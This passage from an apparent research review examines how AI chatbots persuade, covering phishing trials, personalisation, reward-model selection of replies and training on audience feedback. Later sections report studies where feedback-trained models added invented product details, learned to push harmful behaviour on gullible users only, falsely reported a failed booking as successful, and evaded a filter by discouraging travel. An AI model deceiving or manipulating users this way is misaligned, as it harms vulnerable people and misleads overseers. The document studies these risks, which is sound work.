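Higher ratings can still matter, because people may pay more attention to a message they like. The ratings also seem to stay higher when people are told about the targeting. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people pop-up warnings with personality-targeted political advertisements, and the targeted versions kept their advantage. Matz and colleagues found that telling people an AI had fitted advertisements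 to different personalities did not significantly reduce the effect.

Personalisation may have more scope in consumer choices than in politics. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* used people's characteristics to choose which message about energy would lead them to buy more efficient light bulbs. The best single message, about energy independence, led to an estimated average energy intensity of 1.88, where lower is better. Targeting with twenty characteristics lowered this to 1.84. With only ten characteristics, the gain shrank to 0.01, though even that can correspond to a fall of more than half a per cent in energy use.

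That comparison used the best single message, as Tappin and colleagues did, and targeting again did better, but this time more information about each person helped. People may buy a light bulb to save money, for the environment or for its colour, and a shop's message can appeal to whichever reason the customer already has. A political message often has to overcome a reason for disagreeing. LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) reports that very finely targeted messages about climate policy were not "a uniquely powerful persuasion weapon", even though different groups prefer different policies and a message might appeal to those preferences.

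### Deceptive emails

Fraud may be an exception, because a personal detail can make a false claim believable. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. In *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues sent students at Indiana University an email that led to a login page. Of the 487 students whose email seemed to come from a friend, 72 per cent entered their details, compared with 16 per cent of the 94 whose email seemed to come from a stranger at the university.

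AI systems can now collect personal details about someone as well as write the phishing email that uses them. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of phishing email on 101 people. Ordinary emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click. When an AI system researched each recipient and wrote an email based on what it found, 54 per cent clicked, the same as for emails by human experts. If the groups were about equal in size, the 42-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 23 points, so even the low end is a large difference of about 19 points.

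But the ordinary email was a weak alternative. It differed from the others in quality as well as in personal detail, so the trial can't show how much the detail contributed. The Indiana experiment is better on this point because it mainly changed who the sender appeared to be. That is a special use of personal information, though, because a fraudulent email works only if the recipient trusts the apparent sender, while a political argument can convince a reader who doesn't know who wrote it. The outcome is also a single click or login, which is much easier to get than a change in a long-held opinion.

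### Chatbots that know their users

Many chatbots now store what users tell them and mention it in later answers. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested whether this makes a chatbot more persuasive. They told 407 people that a fictional city was planning a flood barrier and that a panel of experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated. It used the same arguments with everybody, but for some people it explained them with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. For some it also added praise, greetings and emojis.

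The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Referring to the person's background made the assistant 7.1 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, and a friendly tone alone made it 7.2 points less persuasive. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. These differences between assistants had no noticeable effect on people's decisions. Depending on the assistant, between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

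The personal references added about 21 words to each answer but no information about floods or budgets. A phrase about explaining things "based on your background" also made the personalisation obvious. This is a shallow use of personal information. An assistant that knows somebody likes gardening can compare a flood barrier to a garden hose, but the comparison doesn't answer any objection the person has. In contrast, the employee who telephoned residents about their flu vaccinations discovered a mistaken belief and corrected it.

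Yazan and colleagues also describe how easily researchers can overestimate the effect of personalisation. In three experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots adapted their answers to people's stated political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. When a fourth experiment added a group without personalised answers, there was no significant difference in persuasiveness. In a far larger experiment, with 77,000 people, personalisation again added little.

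One conversation may be too short for a chatbot to benefit from information about its user. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version had access to the earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality, and a third had no information about the person. People rated the first two as much more personalised than the third.

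On the first day, participants were less inclined to take the informed chatbots' advice, by 0.35 standard deviations for the version with memory and 0.41 for the version with a profile. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its knowledge of participants can't explain their reluctance. It did already have instructions to personalise its answers, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the different instructions may be responsible. By the fifth day, the profile group had closed about half of the gap.

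People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and found it more competent and more useful. These changes were much the same whether or not it knew anything about them, and that knowledge made no clear difference to how close they felt. The study lasted only five days, whereas Amodei warned about AI agents that get to know somebody over years. The chatbot was also giving advice, not trying to change anybody's politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a longer field experiment that did try to change people's politics, and it also achieved little.

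Memory did seem to affect what people revealed. Participants in every group mentioned more personal details over time, but the number rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, although participants reported no greater openness. In a final task, they also accepted more plausible suggestions from the chatbot with memory, but not more impossible ones. Both findings come from exploratory analyses and need replication. If they are replicated, a chatbot with memory would gradually collect the kind of information that the flu department got by telephone, including beliefs and objections that demographic data don't contain.

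## Conversation experiments that separate selection, personal data and mind-reading

A chatbot can persuade someone by choosing its words well, by knowing about them in advance, or by knowing more than they do about the subject. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured these advantages separately in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions.

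Participants first rated a policy on three scales from 0 to 100 and wrote down their reasons. One policy was that Britain should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them without revealing that aim, and rated the policy again. Most of the control group chatted about something non-political instead, such as dogs or working from home. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing any pay, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

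Conversations moved people more than written messages did. A 200-word message from GPT-4o changed opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model changed it by 2.9 points more than that. With GPT-4.5, the message changed opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o and answered a second survey still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect, or between three and four points if that effect was about nine.

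### Choosing the best of twelve replies

In the second and third experiments, some of the chatbots had help from a reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues built and used it in four steps:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, with each person's opinion before and after.
2. They cut every conversation into its possible beginnings: the first exchange, the first two, the first three and so on.
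3. They trained GPT-4o to read a beginning and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also had to predict the person's next message and how they would rate the conversation, which made it less likely to learn quirks of the training data.
4. In a new conversation, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies each time the person sent a message. The reward model scored them, and the person saw only the reply with the highest score.

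Over seven exchanges, the chatbot therefore wrote at least 84 replies and used seven. The reward model was based only on records of what people had read and how their opinions had changed, not on a theory of persuasion.

Selection added 2.32 points to the average effect of two open models from Meta, which was 7.3 points without it. For commercial frontier models, the most capable at the time, it added only 0.63 points to an average of 9.8. It added nothing to their effect in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third, where the reward model chose from 20 replies.

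The gain formula applies here because the comparison group got a single unselected reply at each turn. The best of 12 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87. If the effects of seven replies add up, a τ × r of only 0.20 points per reply is enough to produce a total gain of 2.32 points. For the frontier models in the third experiment, the figure is 0.06.

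Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that frontier models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less variation to select from (a smaller τ in the formula). They cite the spread of the reward model's scores for each chatbot. But the scores of a well-calibrated predictor have a standard deviation of τ × r, not τ, so a small spread could also mean that the reward model was poor at distinguishing good replies from bad ones. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, and may have ranked replies poorly when they came from models at least as capable as itself.

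The reward model compared only replies that the chatbot had written under the same instructions. Replies written under different instructions would probably have differed more, so Hackenburg and colleagues regard the gains they measured as a lower limit.

### A small model with a large judge

Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller of Meta's two models, gained the most from selection. Hackenburg and colleagues report that its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved without selection. By outside estimates, GPT-4o took about 50 times as much computing power to train. The researchers conclude that people with limited computing resources could build a very persuasive system and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

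However, the reward model that chose the small model's words at every turn was a fine-tuned GPT-4o. The experiment therefore shows that a weak model can match a strong one when a strong model chooses its words, but not that a system small enough to run on a laptop can do the same. A persuader would also need the training conversations, though these are fairly cheap. At Barnes's price of about $3.33 for a ten-minute chat, 56,283 of them would cost about $190,000.

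Copying earlier successes worked much less well. Hackenburg and colleagues picked roughly 9,000 conversations after which people's opinions had moved more than expected and trained Meta's models to imitate them. This added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

The winner's curse is a likely explanation. Each conversation has only one listener, so its result is extremely noisy. Suppose conversations' true effects have a standard deviation of two points, while other differences between individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 points. The top quarter of conversations would then look about 19 points better than average but really be only 0.3 points better, so even imitating them perfectly would achieve little. The reward model learned from all the conversations, which let it average out much of this noise.

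Another experiment got the opposite result with written texts. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that rarely refused requests and trained it on conspiracy websites until it refused even less. Further training on persuasive arguments made its texts 0.30 standard deviations more effective. A final stage, which taught it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03.

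The experiment split 835 participants into five groups, so each of these figures has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. The 0.30 gain is also measured against a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites, which may be a weak baseline. Texts by GPT-4 changed opinions no more than a neutral text did, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found effects of six or seven points for similar messages. This experiment may therefore have been poor at detecting persuasion.

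### Selection, size and personal data in the same units

The main advantage of Hackenburg and colleagues' design is that it measured all these methods on the same scale. The table shows how many points each method added and the effect it started from.

| Change | Points added | Effect without it | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 8.6 | 41% |
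| Selecting replies, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Instruction to supply information | 2.29 | 8.3 | 27% |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 | 15% |
| Selecting replies, frontier models | 0.63 | 9.8 | 6% |
| Personal data | 0.43 | 8.5 | 5% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 0.26 | 7.3 | 4% |

The largest gain was between the two versions of GPT-4o. They are thought to be the same size, so the gain presumably came from OpenAI's later training, whose details the company keeps private. The figure for computing power is an extrapolation from models of many sizes. Among open models that had all received the same later training, ten times the computing power added 1.83 points. Among commercial models, the gain was only 0.32 points and could have been zero. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are probably much larger than the March version of GPT-4o, but both were less persuasive.

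Personal data added little to the chatbots' persuasiveness, although it was richer than the demographic details used in many earlier trials. The chatbots received each person's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In the later experiments they could also receive the person's age, education, party and other details. The 95 per cent interval for the gain was 0.22 to 0.64 points, and no method of using the data added more than one point. The gain should have been larger if people differed greatly in which arguments moved them, so the result suggests a small ω.

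But a chatbot without the data could still learn about the listener, because people could state their objections as soon as the conversation began, and the chatbot could answer them. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of knowing about the listener in advance. A persuader who ignored everything the listener wrote might do much worse.

Selection clearly beats personal data only on the open models. On frontier models, the interval for the gain from selection is about 0.2 to 1.05 points, which overlaps the interval for personal data. A campaign using the best models of early 2025 would have had little reason to prefer one method to the other.

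The instruction to supply information had itself done best in a test of eight instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot one of the eight. Seven described a strategy or a mixture of strategies, and the other said only to be as persuasive as possible. Two of the strategies depend most on understanding the listener. *Deep canvassing* begins by drawing out the listener's views, and *moral reframing* argues from the listener's own values. Both did significantly worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. The researchers caution that the strategies may work better when people use them. In a short chat, a model that begins with questions also has fewer turns left to make its case.

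### More claims, and more false ones

To learn why the information instruction worked, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information instruction, compared with fewer than ten under the others. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable differences in persuasion between all the experimental conditions.

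The number of claims explains much less of the gain from selection. Choosing replies with the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation on the open models. At 0.30 points each, those would account for 0.35 points, or about 15 per cent of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model must also have selected for something else, such as better arguments or a better order. The instructions also differed in more than the number of claims they produced. The information instruction told the model to lead with its most compelling evidence, use analogies and anticipate misconceptions, any of which could have helped.

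A version of GPT-4o with access to web search then checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent of them as more accurate than not. On a sample of 198 messages, its accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average scores of two professional fact-checkers. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose:

| Change | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|
| Information instruction, GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62%, against 78% under other instructions |
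| Information instruction, GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | 72%, against 82% |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 12.5 points lower |
| Selecting replies, open models | 2.2 points lower |
| Imitating successful conversations | 4.9 points higher |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining the best model, instruction, training and use of personal data. They predicted the most persuasive combinations from one part of the data and measured them in another, to avoid overstating the effect of combinations that had done well by chance. The 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conditions. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the effect was 26.1 points. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30 per cent, or nearly seven, were false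 or misleading, compared with about one per conversation for an average chatbot.

The false claims may not have made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told Meta's largest model to use fabricated information, its persuasive effect fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In a separate analysis, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of true ones that support its case. Selection for persuasion would then reduce accuracy even if nobody wanted the model to lie and lying didn't make it more persuasive.

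### The winning instruction on newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same information instruction to newer models. Their two experiments, with a total of 19,145 people, covered whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. They measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so their percentages can't be compared with points on a scale from 0 to 100.

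The information instruction brought no overall gain. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 won over 17.1 per cent of people with a plain instruction and 12.7 per cent with the information instruction. In November, the information instruction lowered GPT-5's figure from 20.4 to 11.0 per cent. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it in both experiments, but within the margin of error. The clearest finding is that an instruction chosen because it worked on one set of models made some of their successors less persuasive. Hewitt and colleagues' rules for political advertisements failed similarly at the next election.

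The newer models cited more sources and numbers when given the information instruction. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies, and found that those with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Opinions changed much more in conversations that suggested an action, such as calling a state representative. They also changed more in those where the model asked about the listener's situation or responded to their earlier points, and less in those where it rebutted the listener.

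These are only correlations, and causation may run the other way. A chatbot is more likely to suggest that somebody call a representative if they already seem convinced, and to argue with them if they resist.

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with a campaign video. On college tuition, the video persuaded 13.5 per cent of viewers and the chatbots persuaded 20.3 per cent of people. The chatbots could respond to people, but they also had more time. They typed a median of 614 words, whereas the video lasted no more than a minute. Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments and Grok 4 was the least. In the November experiment, when the topic was the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 16.7 per cent of people and Grok 4 persuaded 10.7 per cent, even though both had the same instructions and the same kind of audience.

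### A game about finding out what the listener wants

A chatbot could have achieved all these results with good general arguments, without working out what any particular person believed. Moore and colleagues designed a game that makes this impossible, at least in the game's strictest form.

One round is about three AI policy proposals, A, B and C, each of which may affect safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose A. The target knows only five. It doesn't know that A speeds up development, that C reduces safety, or that B speeds up development and increases trust. Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust equally, and gives a proposal one point for each improvement it knows of and minus one for each harm.

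| Proposal | Score at first | After the facts about A and C | After all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. To win, the persuader must reveal the facts about A and C and keep quiet about B. Revealing only one of those facts produces a tie, so the target stays with C. Revealing everything makes the target choose B. The right facts to reveal differ from round to round because the target's knowledge and wishes change.

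In the *revealed* version, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and one well-chosen message can win. In the *hidden* version, the persuader has to ask about these things. The target in the first experiment was a bot that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. It always chose the proposal with the highest score, so flattery, eloquence and appeals to authority had no effect.

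OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025 that reasons before it answers, persuaded the bot in 65 per cent of revealed games but only 6 per cent of hidden ones. People persuaded it in 22 per cent of revealed games and 29 per cent of hidden ones. The human results come from 124 participants in an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025). Each of the four percentages is based on about 200 games.

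Moore and colleagues also calculated how well a persuader would do by revealing facts at random. With n random picks from the nine facts, where the same fact can come up twice, the chance of winning is

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that the remaining picks include both useful ones. The result peaks at 7.5 per cent, with six picks. In the hidden games, o3 revealed 5.3 facts on average. Five random picks would win 7.4 per cent of the time, so o3 did no better than chance, although it asked the bot 4.7 questions per game. People asked 6.1 questions and revealed only 2.5 facts. Two or three random picks would have won between 2 and 5 per cent of games, so people chose their facts far better than chance.

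People and o3 seem to have had opposite weaknesses. People did no better when they could see what the target knew and wanted, so they probably struggled to work out which facts to use. o3 was good at working this out once it had the information, but bad at getting that information or determining when it had enough.

Moore and colleagues interpret this as evidence that o3 has an associative theory of mind and people a causal one, but they acknowledge other explanations. o3 may be poor at planning over several steps or at keeping track of what the target has said. It has learned mostly from cooperative conversations, so a partner who never volunteers information may have confused it. GPT-4o classified the persuaders' messages for the bot and may have misclassified some. People also lost about 70 per cent of hidden games, so the game is hard even for those who understand other minds well, though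 a few people won every game they played.

### What changed with human listeners

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot as targets. Each target received a set of likes and dislikes to act on, and a bonus for choosing the proposal that best matched them. In the third, the targets used their own values, which they had stated in a survey beforehand.

| Target | Version | o3 | People | Games (o3, people) |
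|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | about 200 each |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% | about 200 each |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 43, 44 |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% | 35, 62 |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 23, 57 |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | 18, 48 |

With human targets, o3 was ahead in every comparison, but only its leads in the revealed games were statistically significant. The samples were small because the researchers had to discard more than half of the games. The second experiment began with 413 games and ended with 184, after the researchers dropped 47 unfinished games and 182 in which the target's first choice didn't match their assigned values. The same exclusions reduced the third experiment from 422 games to 146.

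The discarded targets had made their mismatched choices before any persuasion began, so dropping them shouldn't favour either kind of persuader, but it means the results describe people who followed the rules carefully. When Moore and colleagues relaxed the exclusions in the third experiment, o3's lead over human persuaders in revealed games remained significant, but the difference between o3's hidden and revealed results was no longer significant. The 94 per cent figure (17 games out of 18) therefore deserves little weight.

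In the second experiment's hidden games, o3 asked a question in fewer than half of the rounds but won 51 per cent of them. Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after receiving the same facts. It would have gone along with o3 in only 2 per cent of these games, and with human persuaders in the same share. So neither kind of persuader won mainly by finding the right two facts.

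Some of the extra success came from cooperation. People volunteered what they wanted, for example by asking which option was best for the environment, so the persuader didn't have to find out. When two proposals were equally good for them, they may have accepted the one the persuader preferred, while the bot kept its first choice. In the second experiment, people almost never ended up with a worse choice than the bot would have made, and in 19 per cent of games they made a better one, so they don't seem to have been misled by clever rhetoric.

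In the third experiment, persuaders could also change what people valued. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which attacks the target's reason for wanting them. In the hidden games, o3 also revealed about twice as many facts as human persuaders did (5.1 versus 2.6). Revealing so many facts lost games with the bot, because every unhelpful fact counted. Human targets tolerated it or may even have been impressed, which would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about the number of claims.

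### Persuasion that takes skill but little mind-reading

Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning how to change their particular beliefs. The hidden games with human targets support this, though less firmly than the title of their paper suggests. o3 failed at such planning when the target was an unhelpful bot, but when people announced what they wanted, it may well have used that information. Doing so takes less skill at asking questions, but may still involve modelling the target.

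Persuasion without planned mind-reading still takes intelligence. In the revealed games against the bot, o3 won about three times as often as people did because it could calculate which facts would change the choice. A chatbot that makes 25 relevant claims in nine minutes has to know the subject, find the evidence that favours its side and fit it to the discussion. Hackenburg and colleagues' smallest model had half a billion parameters, and the gains from computing power show that models of that size persuaded much less than large ones with the same later training. Even their reward model, which worked by selection, needed candidate replies good enough to be worth choosing.

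People also did less mind-reading when they could manage without it. They asked the bot more than six questions per hidden game but asked human targets fewer than two, and still won more often with the humans. Moore and colleagues suggest that careful modelling of another mind takes effort, so people do it only when they have no alternative. They expect such modelling to be more useful against listeners who examine each argument closely, but their experiments didn't test this.

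A newer model, GPT-5, has done well at a related task. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models to give characters in a simulated building particular beliefs by moving objects and directing people between rooms. For instance, to make a character wrongly believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen, the model has to let them see it there, send them out, and then move it. Some tasks required giving one character a false belief about what another believed. GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, though its success depended more on the setting than theirs did.

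So at least one model since o3 can plan several steps ahead to produce a chosen belief. But the characters in these tasks only watch, and the model knows everything they have seen, so it never has to find out what somebody thinks by asking. Slater and colleagues therefore tested something closer to the revealed game than to the hidden one. Even o3 beat people at the revealed game, but it did no better than chance at the hidden one.

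## AI systems trained on audience feedback, and what they learn to do

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a reward model picked the best of a dozen or more replies, while the chatbot that wrote them stayed the same. Developers can also use audience feedback to retrain the language model itself, so that its ordinary drafts resemble the ones that did best before. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisements.

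Advertisers on Facebook can enter the text of an ad and get suggestions for rewording it. They can run up to five variants at once, and Facebook's delivery system shows the best performers more often. The tool's earlier models learned by imitating good advertisements. AdLlama, a later model, started from one of these and then learned from clicks.

### How clicks retrained the writer

Meta first needed a reward model. Many advertisers had already tried several texts with the same image, title and targeting, so the company could collect pairs of advertisements that differed only in their wording. The text with the higher click-through rate counted as the winner of its pair. The reward model gives every text a score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

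P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two texts have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores so that the model assigns high probabilities to the actual winners. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to predict click-through rates directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts. Although the texts in each pair had identical targeting, the platform may still have shown them to different kinds of people, a problem called divergent delivery, which may have distorted the comparison.

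Meta then used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. AdLlama wrote texts, the reward model scored them, and the training maximised

score − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities for each word have moved from those of a reference model. The reward model had learned from human-written advertisements, so its scores would be unreliable for very unusual texts, which the drift penalty discourages. Meta added the length penalty because the model tended to write overly long advertisements. The weights β and α set how much each penalty counts.

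This kind of training is closely related to picking the best of many drafts. Without the length penalty, the ideal result is a model that multiplies each text's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the original texts' scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average score rises by σ/β standard deviations, and the gain formula still works with σ/β in place of m(N). If σ/β is 1.54, a single draft from the retrained model scores as high on average as the best of ten from the old one.

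### What Meta's trial measured

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitating model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for the others, a relative increase of 6.7 per cent (P = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 to 13 per cent for that increase, so the true gain could be anywhere from very small to about twice the estimate.

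Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more variants, about 20 each instead of 17, without creating more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But Facebook favours the variants that perform best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from giving it more variants to choose from. The randomised trial shows that AdLlama raised click-through rates, but not how much of the increase came from better texts rather than more of them.

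Jiang and colleagues treat clicks as a stand-in for purchases, but the trial did not measure purchases or opinions. It did not compare AdLlama's advertisements with ones based on customer research, so it can't show whether training on clicks works better than understanding the audience. It also did not measure whether AdLlama's texts were more or less truthful than the imitating model's.

### Invented details that win

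Competition for an audience can reward false claims even if nobody asks for them. El and Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) with two open eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama-3.1. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 invented people, each of whom read two versions and chose one.

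El and Zou trained each model in two ways. In one, it learned to imitate the versions most of the audience had chosen. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what each invented person thought of the two versions. GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. Win rates are against the original model, so 50 per cent would be a tie.

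| Task | Model | Contests won | Harmful content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
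| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose, from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 for Llama. These increases happened even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful.

Most of the changes are small. If GPT-4o checked one message for each of the 1,024 products in the test set, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. Its false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is very unlikely to be chance. The overall pattern is more convincing than most of the single results, because harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten comparisons between an original model and its trained version. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while containing less disinformation.

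The abstract makes the trade-off between sales and honesty look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from differently trained versions of Llama. In the version with the 6.3 per cent gain, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 per cent. The gain itself means that the trained model won 56.3 per cent of its contests, not that sales increased.

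One of El and Zou's examples suggests why pitches with false details can succeed. The original model wrote a pitch for a watch case without mentioning its material. A trained version added that the case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches, so they could favour an attractive detail without being able to tell that it was false. Real shoppers often can't check such details either until the product arrives.

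When El and Zou showed real people pairs of Llama's sales texts, people chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), almost exactly as often as the simulated shoppers did. This supports the simulation for one model and one task. It doesn't show that false claims caused the preference, since only 2.6 per cent of the trained model's pitches contained any. El and Zou compared the trained models with the original ones, so some of the increase in harmful content could come from further training of any kind. Comparing the trained models with a version trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much the audience's choices contributed.

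The text feedback runs also allow a rare comparison between selection alone and selection with some modelling of the audience. Learning only from the winners raised the average win rate by 3.2 points in sales, 3.3 in elections and 4.1 on social media. When the training also included predicting readers' thoughts, the gains were 3.2, 4.0 and 5.0. Modelling the audience helped a little in two of the three tasks, but most of the gain came from imitating the winners.

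Counting false or manipulative messages doesn't measure how they affect people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) from how much it changes beliefs and decisions (efficacy). It reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health, in which some decisions had real stakes. Running such experiments on a model before and after training on audience feedback would test El and Zou's claim better.

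### Learning which users to manipulate

Unlike an A/B test that picks one winner for everybody, training a conversational model can find a tactic that works on only a few people, because the model can respond differently to different users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with Llama-3-8B, which had already had safety training.

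In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who in effect gave it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the retrained model started the next round. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by things such as drugs, violence or theft. When every user rewarded encouragement to give in to these temptations, the model learned to give it within a few rounds.

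The researchers then made the users more realistic, so that only 2 per cent approved of harmful encouragement and the rest responded well to sound advice. Each conversation came with a short description of the user, which could imply that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

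Suppose the 2 per cent of users who are susceptible approve only of encouragement, and the rest approve only of sound advice. A model would then get 98 per cent approval by giving everyone sound advice, 2 per cent by giving everyone encouragement, and 100 per cent by telling the two groups apart and giving each what it approves of. Distinguishing between users therefore adds only two percentage points over giving everyone sound advice, but in the experiment that was enough for the model to learn to do it.

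So selection can create an implicit model of the audience. The training rewarded Llama for fitting its replies to the user, which requires some way of recognising who will approve of what. Llama learned to do this without being told to look for dependent people or why they would welcome bad advice. In Moore and colleagues' terms, this needs only the associative kind of theory of mind, which maps cues to behaviour. The harmful habits also carried over to situations the model had not trained on.

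These users were fairly easy to recognise in the experiment. The language model had already learned from ordinary text what gullible people are like, much as Jung and An's headline model already contained most of the information it needed to predict clicks. The same targeting appeared when the descriptions didn't reveal that users were gullible, so the wording wasn't essential. But Williams and colleagues did no experiments on real users, partly because of the ethical problems, and instead used another language model to simulate the users' feedback. Real vulnerable people may be harder to recognise and less consistent in what they reward.

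In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. As in the silicone watch case, the users giving feedback couldn't see the relevant fact, which here was that the tool had failed.

The researchers tried to prevent such behaviour by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning bad weather. Adding standard safety examples worked poorly even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also did not detect the problem. The model that manipulated only 2 per cent of users scored about the same as the original model.

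### Feeds that learned from people's arguments

Most evidence from real users comes from social media feeds, which choose among posts that people have already written. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied Twitter shortly before it became X. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting whether each user would reply, repost, linger or react otherwise.

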